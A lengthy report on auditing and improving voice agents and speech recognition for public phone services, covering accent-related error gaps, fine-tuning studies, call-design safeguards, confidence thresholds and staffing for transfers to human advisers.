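The gap is 10 points, with an interval from 3 to 17. It is statistically significant because this interval excludes zero, even though the two intervals in the table meet at 86%. The interval for the gap is therefore a better test than whether the two in the table overlap.

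A small test can miss the same gap. With 30 independent calls per group, the interval would run from 8 points in Bradford callers' favour to 28 points against them. A supplier could call this "no significant difference", even though the result would be consistent with a very large one.

The report should also give the time and number of attempts, the phones people used, the software version, and the reasons for leaving out any calls. It should show the gap before and after adjustment. Before it sees the results, the agency should decide what gap it will accept.

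### Compared with what?

A voice agent's 80% means little until the agency knows how callers would fare without it. If the agency is deciding whether to replace a keypad menu or a queue for staff, it should test those too, with the same kinds of callers and tasks. If it has already decided to buy a voice agent, the useful comparison is another supplier's product. Suppose the results were:

| Service | Other pensioners | Bradford accents | Gap |
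|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad menu | 72% | 70% | 2 points |
| Staff queue | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
| Voice agent | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The voice agent has the widest gap between the two groups but serves both at least as well as the alternatives do. Its one-point lead over staff for Bradford callers could easily be due to chance, so the audit would show a clear gain only for other callers. If the agent's rate for Bradford callers were 70%, it would raise the average while making their service worse. The comparison must count people who hang up while waiting for staff or can't use the keypad.

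Staff aren't a neutral standard, because people also judge accents. In White Rose's *Tackling accent bias*, the researcher Gisela Tomé Lourido says that these judgements usually reflect what listeners assume about the speaker's class, race, nationality or other characteristics, rather than the way the person speaks. Some people in her research had lost confidence and become reluctant to take up opportunities. A caller may complete a call and still receive worse service because the adviser treated them as stupid or dishonest.

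Trained listeners can also misunderstand a dialect, even one that is common in their own city, as the Philadelphia court reporters did. But their 82.9% isn't an estimate of how well advisers understand callers, because an adviser can ask "Do you mean it hasn't come?" and usually knows what people ring about. Neither source measures how often advisers fail callers because of the callers' accents, so an agency has to measure that on its own calls. Reviewers can listen for rudeness and disbelief as well as wrong answers.

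### Monitoring after launch

An audit covers one version of the software on particular days, but suppliers change their models, and DWP tunes its speech recognition every month. The agency can detect a sudden drop in accuracy by keeping a fixed set of consented recordings from each group and replaying them after every change. The supplier shouldn't have access to these recordings, because the supplier could train on them and improve the score without improving the service.

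Live calls are harder to monitor because the agency usually doesn't know the caller's accent. It can compare areas, language choices and benefit types instead. For each, it can track how often callers are asked to repeat themselves, how often they hang up or get transferred, and how many call again within a week. Figures from before the launch show whether an area already differed from the others.

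Comparing areas makes a gap look much smaller than it is. Suppose a group's calls fail 12% of the time and everyone else's fail 2% of the time. The group makes 20% of the calls in one area and 5% in another:

20% × 12% + 80% × 2% = 4.0%

5% × 12% + 95% × 2% = 2.5%

A 10-point gap between people appears as only a 1.5-point gap between areas. With thousands of calls a month, the agency could still detect it, but a manager might dismiss it as minor. If a difference between areas is unexplained, the agency should listen to calls or run a new test with recruited callers.

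Each month, staff should also ring back a random sample of people who gave up, because an end-of-call survey misses them. Calling at different times of day will reach more of them.

People who don't answer also affect the result. Suppose staff try to contact 100 people and reach 60, of whom 24 still need help. That is 40% of those reached, but the share of all 100 could be anywhere from 24% to 64%. Publishing both limits is more honest than assuming that the 40 who didn't answer are like the 60 who did.

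### What audits have changed

Past audits have changed how researchers test speech recognition. When Liu and colleagues, then at Facebook, argued for better statistics in 2021, their leading example was the 2020 Stanford audit. One of them, Irina-Elena Veliche, later led the work on Fair-speech, a collection of commands built to test fairness and used in several later audits. Herron and colleagues then re-examined the dataset's apparent gap between men and women. But Fair-speech includes no children or old adults, so it can't show how well a system would understand Jean.

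There is less evidence that audits have improved products. In the clearest case, Apple sharply reduced how often its voice assistant cut off people who stammer, but Apple was studying its own product. The best precedent for outside audits comes from facial analysis software. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit after which the companies involved narrowed their error gaps. Speech recognition has no equally clear example, and its accent gaps have not narrowed reliably.

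Publicity may not be enough to make companies acknowledge a problem. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents of harm involving AI with the risks that companies reported to US investors before and after each one. For half of the incidents, the company never mentioned that type of risk. In 82 discrimination incidents, the company hadn't already mentioned discrimination by AI. Only one of these led the company to mention it in its next filing.

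Companies have begun to mention such risks more often. For discrimination and offensive content affecting groups of people, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then. The change followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with new rules, so the incidents don't seem to have caused it. A general warning to investors also doesn't show that a product has improved. The incidents came largely from news reports and covered all kinds of AI, so the study provides little evidence about misheard calls, which seldom make the news.

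In Britain, the main attempt to bring dialect research into the testing of public phone lines is a partnership between the University of Sheffield and ICS.AI, which supplies voice agents to councils. It began in December 2025 with a review, led by Chris Montgomery, of research on British accents and dialects. According to the University of Sheffield's *Ey up, AI! Landmark study helps AI better understand accents and dialects*, the review found far less research on how listeners recognise and judge accents than on how people speak.

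The university also cites a survey in which 52% of UK residents, and 71% of those in Scotland, were concerned that AI might struggle to understand them. The survey did not measure how often AI fails to understand people, and the NatWest test found no general disadvantage for Scottish speakers.

The project's plans include much of what a good audit needs. Government Transformation reports that the team intends to test with real users, measure differences in performance and feed the results back into the system. *AI that understands Britain*, a June 2026 announcement from ICS.AI, said the company was already applying the approach with councils in Derby, Renfrewshire and Bristol. It described the software as "equitably handling regional accents" but gave no error rates or completion rates for any group.

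ICS.AI commissioned the study and sells the product, so councils should ask who will choose the test callers and whether the university can publish a poor result. The three councils could also run their own tests without waiting for the framework. If Renfrewshire and Bristol gave the same tasks to local callers, they would have the first public comparison of how one council phone system handles two different British accents.

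## Improving recognition for the callers a service has

If an audit shows that some callers are not getting service because the recogniser mishears them, the agency can replace the recogniser, give it a list of local names, or train it on more suitable speech. The first two options need no training recordings, so it makes sense to try them first.

### Changing supplier

Switching to a different recogniser can reduce errors more than fine-tuning the existing one. Haq and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron, a small model built for live speech, on British financial questions with telephone-style audio, which lowered its average word error rate from 18.2% to 16.1%. Cohere's hosted product had a rate of 15.3% without fine-tuning by the bank, and Qwen3-ASR had a rate of 11.1% when given complete recordings.

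The team also had a language model turn each transcript into a data request with five fields, such as the time period. A request counted as correct only if all five were right. Fine-tuning raised Nemotron's share of correct requests from 66.5% to 67.9%, compared with 70.1% for Cohere and 73.7% for Qwen3-ASR.

Products with lower word error rates generally produced more correct requests, but there were exceptions. When Qwen3-ASR received audio one second at a time, with other people talking in the background, it got half the words wrong. It still led to a correct request 67% of the time, because most of its errors were filler.

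Speed and running costs limit the choice. Nemotron had less than a third of the delay of the one-second version of Qwen3-ASR and used less than half the memory. Suppliers can also make a model cheaper to run by pruning it, which means removing some of its layers. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), even light pruning of a small version of Whisper raised the error rate from 23.3% to 32.9% for white speakers and from 17.9% to 28.9% for Asian speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate at every level of pruning. Switching to a cheaper version is therefore a reason to repeat the audit.

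### Lists of local names and places

Speech recognition models often get names wrong because most names are rare in training data, but even well-known names can be misrecognized. In the NatWest test, the models got the name of one common UK retailer right in only 56.3% of 2,703 transcripts and produced 197 different versions of it.

An agency can give the recogniser a list of streets, schools and places that callers are likely to mention. The simplest method adds a bonus, b, to any candidate transcript that contains a listed name:

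score = log P(text | audio) + b × number of listed names in the text

Suppose the recogniser rates "a cool little" as ten times as likely as "Eccleshill". A bonus of 3 multiplies the odds of "Eccleshill" by about 20 (e³), making it about twice as likely as "a cool little". But when a caller really says "a cool little flat", the same bonus may cause the recogniser to transcribe it as "Eccleshill flat".

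Long lists create more chances for such confusion. Newer systems first search for entries that sound like the recording and pass only those to the recogniser. *BR-ASR* (Gong, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that cuts a list of 200,000 entries to about 20 in 20 milliseconds. Expanding the list to 200,000 entries raised the overall error rate by only 0.3 percentage points, and the recogniser needed no retraining.

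Lists can greatly reduce errors in names. *KeyASRBench* (2026) cites a 73.6% reduction on a voice assistant task after Apple retrieved similar-sounding names from users' personal databases. *Peeking Into The Future For Contextual Biasing* (2025) halved such errors on audiobook recordings. A poor list seems to do little harm to other words. In *Lightweight Prompt Biasing for Contextualized End-to-End ASR Systems* (2025), an irrelevant or inaccurate list raised the general error rate by 0.06 points. These results don't compare accents, so they don't show whether lists narrow the gap between them. A search that matches only the standard pronunciation of a name could even widen that gap.

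In an identity check, a list holding only the surname on the caller's account would make the recogniser favour that surname even when an impostor said something similar. A list of every surname in the agency's records avoids this.

### Fine-tuning on real calls

The best evidence on fine-tuning for a public service comes from the University of Bath and the transcription company Wyser. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, published in January 2025, they fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on real calls to two Scottish organisations. An advice charity in the north-east supplied 47 hours of calls about problems such as debt, benefits and immigration. A housing association in the south-east supplied 46 hours about waiting lists, moves and complaints about neighbours. Professional transcribers typed out the calls and labelled the accents.

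The researchers trained a separate model for each organisation. They tested both models on about five more hours of calls from each, and on a public set of British and Irish accents recorded in a studio. The table gives the word error rates:

| Model | Advice charity | Housing association | Studio recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 33.6% | 22.2% | 3.6% |
| Fine-tuned on advice calls | 24.0% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
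| Fine-tuned on housing calls | 30.8% | 17.3% | 4.0% |

Training on an organisation's own calls cut its error rate by 29% at the charity and 22% at the housing association. Training on the other organisation's calls achieved less than a third of that improvement. Some of the benefit carried over to speakers of a different Scottish dialect, but an agency that buys a model tuned for another region shouldn't expect most of the benefit. The part that carried over may not come from dialect, because the two sets of calls also had telephone sound, unscripted speech and housing problems in common.

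The figures probably overstate how much better the models recognised speech. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the transcribers' habits, such as writing "alright" instead of "all right", and matching those habits lowers the error rate. The calls included advisers as well as callers, and if the same advisers spoke in the training and test calls, some of the gain may apply only to their voices. The researchers did find real corrections when they read the transcripts, such as "female" where the original model had written "email". The tuned models also recognised Scots words such as "dinnae" (don't) better.

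Fine-tuning also introduced some new errors. On the studio recordings, "Courtney" became "court name", and "snowing" became "now ending" in one model and "9" in the other. The paper suggests that the models had come to rely too much on sound and too little on context. The model trained on housing calls also turned "half past 10" into "10.30 pm". The paper counts this as a trivial difference in format, but the speaker never said "pm", and on a real call the error could make someone 12 hours late for an appointment.

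Fine-tuning may make recognition worse for everyone else, though in the Bath study this effect was small. The error rate on the studio recordings rose from 3.6% to 4.0%, but the rise disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences in spelling, spacing and dates. NatWest's results varied by model. Fine-tuning Nemotron reduced errors for all four accent groups and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 2.3 percentage points to 1.5. Fine-tuning Parakeet narrowed the gap from 2.7 points to 1.7, but the average error rate barely changed, and the rate for people with non-British accents rose from 16.2% to 16.6%. That rise could be due to chance, but an agency with many callers from abroad should include their speech in both the training and test data.

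The Bath study can't show whether fine-tuning narrowed a gap, because it has no comparison group of callers with other accents making the same kinds of call.

### Actors in place of callers

Calls about debt or immigration are hard to use for training because they are private. In the first Bath study, the university's researchers worked only with public recordings. The company kept the calls on its own servers and had to destroy them within three months, so nobody can now test a newer recogniser on them.

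The team's next study, *Inclusive ASR for Critical Public Services* (Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues, August 2025), describes fine-tuning on real calls as infeasible for services such as legal aid and housing support. The researchers instead collected more than 200 hours of simulated calls, in which actors spoke in regional UK dialects, and fine-tuned several models on them. They report that this improved the models' real-world performance. Their abstract gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of real calls the simulated ones provided. Wyser has announced a grant of more than £1 million for a second phase of the programme, with partners that include Scotland's Citizens Advice association and the employment body Acas.

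Actors can give a recogniser examples of local words and grammar if they improvise instead of reading a script. They speak too clearly for a fair test, though, so the agency still has to test the recogniser on real callers.

Another source is volunteers who read aloud sentences written by speakers of the dialect. *RESPIN-S1.0* used this approach to collect more than 10,000 hours of speech about farming and finance in dialects of nine Indian languages. Smaller collections don't always help enough. Hassan, Fatema and colleagues built a 78-hour collection of regional Bengali and found that large speech models still performed badly on the dialects after fine-tuning.

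An agency with little money should choose recordings that cover the features causing the errors. Mojarad and Tang found that when African American speakers dropped both a consonant and a verb, the effects on errors added up but didn't multiply. If that holds more widely, training on one feature should help even in sentences that contain several. The agency can also find suitable speech without knowing each caller's background. *Privacy Preserving Data Selection for Bias Mitigation in Speech Models* (2025) trained a separate model to predict, without using personal details, which recordings came from badly served groups, then added more speech of that kind. The largest reduction in error rates ranged from 16% to 39%, depending on the dataset.

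### Giving weight to the worst-served group

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the average penalty over all the recordings, so a small group has little influence. Group-weighted training tries to lower the penalty of whichever group has the highest. In the standard version, each group's share of the total, q, starts out equal. After each round the software multiplies it by a factor that grows with that group's penalty, L, and then rescales the shares to add up to one:

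new q ∝ old q × e^(ηL)

Here η sets how fast the shares change. Suppose two groups have penalties of 2 and 1, and η is 0.1. After one round the first group's share rises only from 50% to 52.5%. If the penalties stay the same for 50 rounds, it reaches 99.3%, and the model has almost stopped training on the other group.

Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) showed in *CTC-DRO* that this happens in practice. They trained models on sets of six languages, and the standard method worsened recognition of the worst-served language in 7 of 14 settings. One cause was that the penalty also rises with the length of a recording. Spanish was among the best-recognised languages but got extra weight because its recordings were long. Their version compares batches of equal length and slows the growth of any share that is already large. It improved recognition of the worst-served language in all 14 settings.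 In one, that language's character error rate fell from 90.0% to 57.5%, and the average fell from 26.0% to 24.3%.

Those groups were languages, which differ more than dialects do. The closest test for accents is *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, which used conversations by people with 26 accents of English. It compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that adds group weighting and two other fairness terms. The gap is between the best-served and worst-served accents:

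| Model | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: gap | Combined: average | Combined: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 26.7% | 30.1 points | 24.1% | 30.8 points |
| Whisper medium | 31.8% | 47.6 points | 28.2% | 35.3 points |
| Whisper small | 32.9% | 39.4 points | 30.3% | 45.1 points |
| Whisper base | 38.7% | 47.9 points | 33.7% | 59.8 points |
| Whisper tiny | 48.9% | 54.1 points | 41.0% | 57.8 points |
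| Seamless large | 29.4% | 43.3 points | 27.1% | 37.6 points |
| Seamless medium | 40.5% | 50.8 points | 29.0% | 29.0 points |

The combined method lowered the average error rate for every model but widened the gap for four of the seven. With Whisper small, the average fell by 2.6 points while the gap grew by 5.7. These figures don't show what happened to the worst-served speakers. If the best-served accent's rate fell from 15% to 9%, the worst-served accent's rate would have gone from 54.4% to 54.1%. If the best rate stayed at 15%, the worst would have risen to 60.1%. A buyer therefore needs to see the worst-served group's own error rate before and after. Some of these changes may also be due to chance, because the 40-hour collection covers so many accents.

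Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement here, so an agency should try it before more complex methods. Without fine-tuning, Whisper large had an average error rate of 58.3% and a gap of 114 points.

The gap between two groups can also widen when recognition improves for both. In the Speech Accessibility Project competition, the five best entries made far fewer errors than untuned Whisper for people with Parkinson's disease and people with ALS, but the gap between the two groups grew from 0.2 points to 2.7.

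Some researchers have instead tried to remove signs of accent or gender from a model's internal calculations, with little success. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) describes one setting in which 99.87% of one group's recordings came to resemble another group's inside the model, yet recognition got worse. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) reports that training a model either to use or to ignore such signs had no tangible effect on fairness.

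### Adapting a model to one speaker

Storing a full copy of the recogniser for every caller would be impractical. Engineers can leave the original model unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each speaker. A common design replaces a block of the model's numbers, W, with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much narrower blocks. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With B and A each 16 numbers wide, training has to set only 32,000.

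Katkov and Liotta (2026), in *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, trained each individual adapter on about 17 minutes of transcribed speech from one volunteer. (They identified volunteers by account, which may not always mean one person.) They also trained a shared adapter on all the selected volunteers' recordings. For the tenth of volunteers whom Whisper medium recognised worst, the individual adapters cut the error rate by 5.1 points and the shared one cut it by 6.7. For the best-recognised fifth, the gains were 0.1 and 0.5 points. Both kinds of adapter thus raised average accuracy and narrowed the gap between the worst- and best-recognised volunteers.

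The gain for the worst-recognised volunteers is probably somewhat inflated. The researchers picked them by Whisper's errors on the test recordings themselves, so they partly selected recordings on which the original model happened to make more errors than it usually would for those speakers.

A personal adapter suits someone who uses the same device every day. A benefits line would have to know who was calling before it could load their adapter, and most people would need many calls to supply 17 minutes of speech. An agency could offer personal adapters to frequent callers with severely impaired speech. For everyone else, a shared adapter trained on speech from hard-to-recognise callers is more practical.

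### Correcting the transcript with a language model

Suppliers can also add a language model to correct transcripts after recognition, but it can introduce errors into correct sentences. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct its own transcripts of English medical dictation. Without the audio, it introduced errors into 12.8% of the transcripts that had been perfect, in one case changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". With the audio, it introduced errors into 2.3% of them.

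The average error rate didn't show this difference, because it improved by just under one point in both cases. Some of the new errors were only changes in spelling. The instructions differed as well as the audio, so the audio may not explain the whole improvement. The test didn't cover dialect.

Correcting transcripts with a language model seems to help most where recognition is poor. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) found that GPT models substantially improved transcripts of West Frisian, a minority language in the Netherlands. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), weak recognisers gained a lot from correction, while strong ones gained little or got worse. The language models could repair a misspelt drug name such as "fexifenadine", but struggled when "metformin" had become "warfarin", because warfarin is also a real drug.

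Correction can also rewrite dialect. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words* (2025) warns that unnecessary corrections push transcripts towards formal written language. Changing "It were due Tuesday" to "It was due Tuesday" does the caller no harm and may help a classifier trained on standard English. But changing "he be working" to "he is working" removes the meaning that he works regularly. Fine-tuning can lead a recogniser to make the same changes if transcribers tidy up the grammar in its training data.

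An agency can limit the damage by using corrected text only to work out why someone is calling. It should keep the original transcript and never let a language model working from text alone change a name, number or medicine.

### Changing the caller's accent

Accent conversion changes a recording so that the same words are heard in another accent. A supplier could use it before recognition or to make callers easier for staff to understand. *AccentCanvas* (2026) presents a system that matched the requested accent better than the systems it was compared with, but with more recognition errors. Converting a caller's speech could therefore add errors instead of removing them, and an adviser who heard only the converted voice would have no way to notice.

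Choi and Choi regard accent as part of a person's identity, so even accurate conversion wouldn't satisfy them. Callers no longer have to change how they speak, but the agency changes their accent without being asked. If an agency uses conversion at all, it should tell callers and let them turn it off.

### Who owns the recordings

People who supply recordings give a company something it can sell. In the first Bath study the calls had to be destroyed, but deleting a recording doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it. A supplier could fine-tune its product on recordings of Bradford callers, delete them as promised, and charge other councils for the improved version.

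An agency has more control if it runs the model itself. Under its data rules, NatWest could fine-tune only models it could download and train in-house, which ruled out Cohere's hosted product. An agency that uses a hosted product should settle in the contract who keeps the fine-tuned model, whether the supplier may use it for other customers, and what the community gets in return, such as a lower price or a copy of the recordings for its own projects.

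Contributors also need to know when they can withdraw their recordings. Before training, the agency can delete a recording. Afterwards, the only sure way to remove its influence is to repeat the fine-tuning from the original model without that recording.

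## Designing the call so that a misheard caller gets through

Even a recogniser trained on local speech will mishear some callers, so the call needs ways to catch errors and work around those the software can't correct. Most of these safeguards are scripts, settings and staff rotas, which an agency can change without retraining the recogniser.

### Confirming what the line heard

A voice agent can read a detail back or ask the caller to spell it, but agents are poor at deciding when to do so. Ray and Barres ran every task in τ-Elicitation under two sets of instructions. One suggested that the agent check letter by letter when unsure. The other required a fixed sequence for every detail: ask for it, get a spelling or read it back, correct any error, get the caller's agreement, and only then save it. Depending on the model, the fixed sequence raised the share of tasks completed in all three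 sound conditions by 14 to 31 percentage points. It added 21 to 28 seconds to a call.

The sequence helps partly because the agent no longer has to detect that it may have misheard. When they could choose whether to check a detail, the OpenAI and Google agents checked about 65% of the details they had got wrong and 50% of those they had got right. The published results don't show whether the sequence narrowed the gap between the voices each agent handled best and worst. Even with the sequence, agents completed only 37% to 54% of tasks in all three conditions.

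Asking callers to spell their names does not reliably get them through an identity check. τ-Voice told every agent to ask for names letter by letter, and to ask again if the identity check failed, but identity checks still stopped more calls than anything else. Reading a detail back and also asking for a spelling seems to work better than doing only one. When agents in τ-Elicitation first got a detail wrong, 35% of the errors ended up corrected if the agent did both, compared with about 25% if it did only one. The agents chose which errors to check, so the errors in these groups may have differed in difficulty.

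If six details each took an extra 25 seconds, a call would last two and a half minutes longer. An agency could use the full sequence only for details where an error could misdirect money or medicine, and a quick read-back for the rest.

The line also has to confirm what it heard before it acts. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that fails an agent for placing a wrong order, even if the agent later cancels it. That rule is sensible for a benefits line, where a payment could go to the wrong account before anyone corrects the number. The paper also distinguishes asking for clarification from recovering the correct information. An agent that asks for a house number and then mishears the reply has used up the caller's time and still doesn't have the right address.

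### Spelling a medicine

Carbimazole treats an overactive thyroid and carbamazepine treats epilepsy. Their spellings first differ at the fifth letter, so a recogniser that mishears one letter could select the wrong drug. Letter names are easy to confuse over the phone. "B", "D", "P" and "T" share a vowel and differ only in a brief consonant, while "M" and "N" differ even less. The phonetic alphabet replaces each letter with a longer word that is easier to distinguish, such as "Mike" for "M" and "November" for "N".

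This safeguard makes more work for the caller. To spell carbamazepine, she has to know its 13 letters and think of a code word for each, possibly while ill. Healthwatch Doncaster pointed out that this work falls mostly on people with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English. Spelling aloud is also likely to be harder for people who stammer or have aphasia.

The line could make fewer demands on callers by accepting any clear word for a letter, such as "M for mother", or by letting them read the medicine's name from the packet. After confirming the caller's identity, it could also read out the medicines on their repeat prescription and let them choose. Ray and Barres drew their medicines from a standard list but didn't show that list to the agents, so their poor results don't rule out this approach. If the line still can't identify the medicine, a member of staff should take over.

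### Asking a different question

The best evidence on what to do after a failed answer is more than 20 years old. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, had 46 people, mostly students and university staff, book meeting rooms by phone. In half of the experiment, the system chose at random from ten responses whenever it failed to understand. The table shows how often it correctly understood the caller's next answer after seven of them:

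| System's response | Next answer understood |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64% |
| Gave a full help message | 59% |
| Gave short examples of possible answers | 57% |
| Asked the same question again | 49% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 49% |
| Asked the caller to repeat the answer | 34% |
| Stayed silent | 31% |

Asking callers to repeat themselves worked badly, although many callers hear that request first. Moving on meant trying another way to reach the same goal. If the system couldn't tell whether someone wanted a large or small room, it suggested a particular room and asked if that would do. Similarly, a benefits line that fails to recognize Jean's opening sentence could ask, "Are you waiting for a payment?" She can answer in one word, and the software has fewer likely answers to choose between.

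In the other half of the experiment, a person listened to the call and chose the response. The success rate for native English speakers stayed at 85%. For non-native speakers it rose from 32% to 57%, which cut the gap between the groups from 54 percentage points to 28. This is the clearest sign that call design alone can narrow a gap, because both halves used the same recogniser. However, only 12 participants were non-native speakers, split between the two halves, and the person choosing the responses could hear words the software had missed.

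Asking callers to repeat themselves worked 53% of the time when that person chose it. It makes sense after a passing noise, such as a slammed door, but not when the software can't recognize the caller's pronunciation or wording. A current voice agent might be able to tell these cases apart, but no comparable trial on a public line seems to have tested one.

The system's wording also matters, because many people blame themselves when a machine misunderstands them. *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024) drew its advice from interviews and workshops with 16 multicultural users of voice assistants. It recommends keeping repairs short and directing blame away from the speaker, so "I didn't catch that" is better than "Please speak more clearly".

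### Keypad entry

Keypad entry avoids speech recognition. It suits dates of birth, account numbers and yes-or-no answers, but not postcodes or names. Some callers, such as the woman recovering from a stroke who needed speakerphone, can't press keys easily, so a line should accept speech or keys at every step where both are practical.

The keypad can also serve as a fallback for the whole call. A member of parliament asked DWP how it redirected people to a human operator if its automated lines couldn't understand their voices. In an undated answer published by Parallel Parliament, the department said that its two speech-steered lines went back to a menu of options if they didn't understand a caller or the caller chose not to speak. A menu gives someone with a strong accent a way through, but it brings back the long lists that made the old menus hard to use. If the caller speaks, the menu plays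 only when the software detects that it has failed, so a caller whose "not come" was misheard as "now come" wouldn't hear it.

### Settings that decide who reaches a person

Each answer the system fails to understand makes the call less likely to succeed. Bohus and Rudnicky estimated that when the share of such answers in their system rose from 10% to 30%, the chance of success fell from 90% to 52%. A reasonable design changes the question after one failure and offers to transfer the caller to a person after two.

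Much of this is under the control of the organisation that runs the line. Healthwatch Doncaster found that GP surgeries using Emma or similar systems could change these settings, though many didn't know it:

| Setting | Effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass list | Calls from listed numbers go straight to a person | Almost no patients know about it |
| Number of requests | Sets how often a caller must ask for a person | Callers may give up after asking once |
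| Trigger words | Phrases such as "reception" or "book a follow-up" cause a transfer | The software has to recognise them |
| No smartphone or internet | Can transfer callers who say they have neither | Transfer is not automatic, and most surgeries had never checked |
| Other languages | Lets the caller use another language | Patients may not know it exists |

The bypass list is the most useful of these for people the software can't understand, because it depends on the caller's number and not their voice. A listed patient who rings from a relative's phone will still reach the software. Practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that the list was one of the most valuable things they had. But some surgeries accept requests to join it only by email or online form, which excludes many of the people it is for. Healthwatch also dealt with complaints about vulnerable patients who were already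 on the list but hadn't been told, and neither had their relatives. Staff should offer the list at the desk and by post, let relatives apply, and confirm when they have added a number.

Trigger words for reaching a person, such as "reception", work least well for the callers who need them most, because software that can't recognise "appointment" in someone's accent may miss "reception" too. A key that always connects the caller to a person would solve this, provided the greeting mentions it. The greeting should also offer each available language in that language.

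Some clinicians argue that callers should have to ask only once to reach a person. The objection is that callers may all ask at once, as they did at the West London surgery where patients learned to refuse to talk to Emma and the queues returned. An open choice can require staff to take most calls, as in Riverside, California. TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026) reports that callers to the city's non-emergency line press 1 for an employee or 2 for a voice agent called Rivy, and can switch to a person at any time. Rivy had taken 8,919 calls and staff about 129,000. About a quarter of Rivy's calls went on to a person, but the city's figures don't show why, or how many of those callers Rivy had misheard. The city offers the choice because other agencies had received complaints after making AI the only way to reach them.

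### Setting a confidence threshold

A line can also transfer callers without waiting for them to ask, whenever its confidence score falls below a set threshold. Suppose the software misunderstands 40 of every 1,000 calls from most people, but 200 of every 1,000 from a group whose accent it handles badly. Transferred callers wait 20 minutes for staff. Two possible thresholds might give these results:

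| Threshold | Callers | Sent to staff | Average added wait | Misunderstood calls not caught, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Most | 5% | 1 minute | 10 |
| High | Badly understood group | 25% | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Low | Most | 2% | 24 seconds | 25 |
| Low | Badly understood group | 10% | 2 minutes | 125 |

A quarter of the group's callers are transferred and wait 20 minutes, while the rest don't wait at all, so the group's average wait is five minutes. Lowering the threshold cuts that average by three minutes, but 75 more of the group's calls in every 1,000 go wrong without anyone noticing, so neither setting removes the disadvantage.

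Some callers wait unnecessarily because the system rejects answers it has understood correctly. In the 2005 experiment, these made up about 40% of the answers rejected for low confidence, and the same share is assumed for the high threshold above. However, Bohus and Rudnicky estimated that accepting a wrong interpretation harmed the chance of success about twice as much as failing to reach any interpretation. That favours a high threshold, although the participants in their experiment did not face a 20-minute queue.

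### Why the remedy depends on staff

The length of the queue depends on how many calls the threshold sends to it. Suppose 100 people ring each hour, 20 of them from the badly understood group. The high threshold transfers nine:

80 × 5% + 20 × 25% = 9

One adviser who averages six minutes a call can handle the average load, at up to ten calls an hour, but callers would wait a long time because calls arrive unevenly and vary in length. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that this variation is random and nobody hangs up, gives an average wait of 54 minutes. With two advisers, the average wait is about a minute and a half. With the low threshold, only 3.6 calls an hour would be transferred, and one adviser could answer them after an average wait of about three and a half minutes, but more misunderstood calls would go undetected.

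A second adviser therefore makes the high threshold bearable, and an agency that can't afford one will be tempted to lower the threshold. Recruiting an adviser may also be hard, as surgeries in South Yorkshire found. One surgery employed eight receptionists for more than 16,600 patients. An agency that counts on the software to cut staff should first work out how many people it needs to answer the calls the software can't handle.

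### Checking the scores by group

The threshold works only if misunderstood calls tend to get lower confidence scores than the rest. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that rejecting low-confidence cases can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Suppose the software understands 96 of 100 calls from most people and 60 of 100 from another group. In the first group, the threshold removes three misunderstood calls and two understood ones, and accuracy on the remaining calls rises to 99%. In the second, the scores are misleading, so the threshold removes five misunderstood calls and 20 understood ones, and accuracy falls to 53% (40 of 75). The gap grows from 36 points to 46.

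*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that handing uncertain cases to people is not neutral, because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Speech recognisers can also give high confidence scores to words they get wrong. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), one recogniser gave its wrong words a score of 0.87, while another gave 0.70. With a threshold of 0.8, the first would accept many errors that the second would flag as uncertain.

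Confidence scores are not always less reliable for dialects. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) predicted that one model's confidence would be least reliable on Indian English. But the model's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.063 on that task, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven others. This was a single test on written text, so it is weak evidence about accents on the phone, but it is a reason to test the scores before assuming which group they fail.

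An auditor can check whether confidence scores are equally reliable across accents by comparing how often the software was right for each group on calls with similar scores. If the software is right on 90% of calls scored at about 0.9 for most pensioners but only 70% for those with Bradford accents, the scores overstate its accuracy for Bradford callers, and the line transfers too few of them. Similar transfer rates for the two groups could then be a sign of a problem. The agency can't set a separate threshold for an accent if it doesn't know which callers have it, but it can require confirmation of high-stakes requests whatever the score.

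### Handing the call over

A transfer does little for the caller if she has to start again. The system should give the adviser her reason for calling and the details it has collected, and mark which ones she has confirmed. It should also show how many attempts failed, so that the adviser knows to check the transcript and doesn't mistake frustration for rudeness. A short recording of her original answer would help when the transcript looks wrong.

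When the queue is long, a call-back spares callers the wait on hold. The system should use the number the network supplies and ask the caller to confirm it by pressing a key, which avoids misheard digits. Staff should offer a time for the call and try again if the first call goes unanswered. The agency should count the time until it calls back as waiting time.

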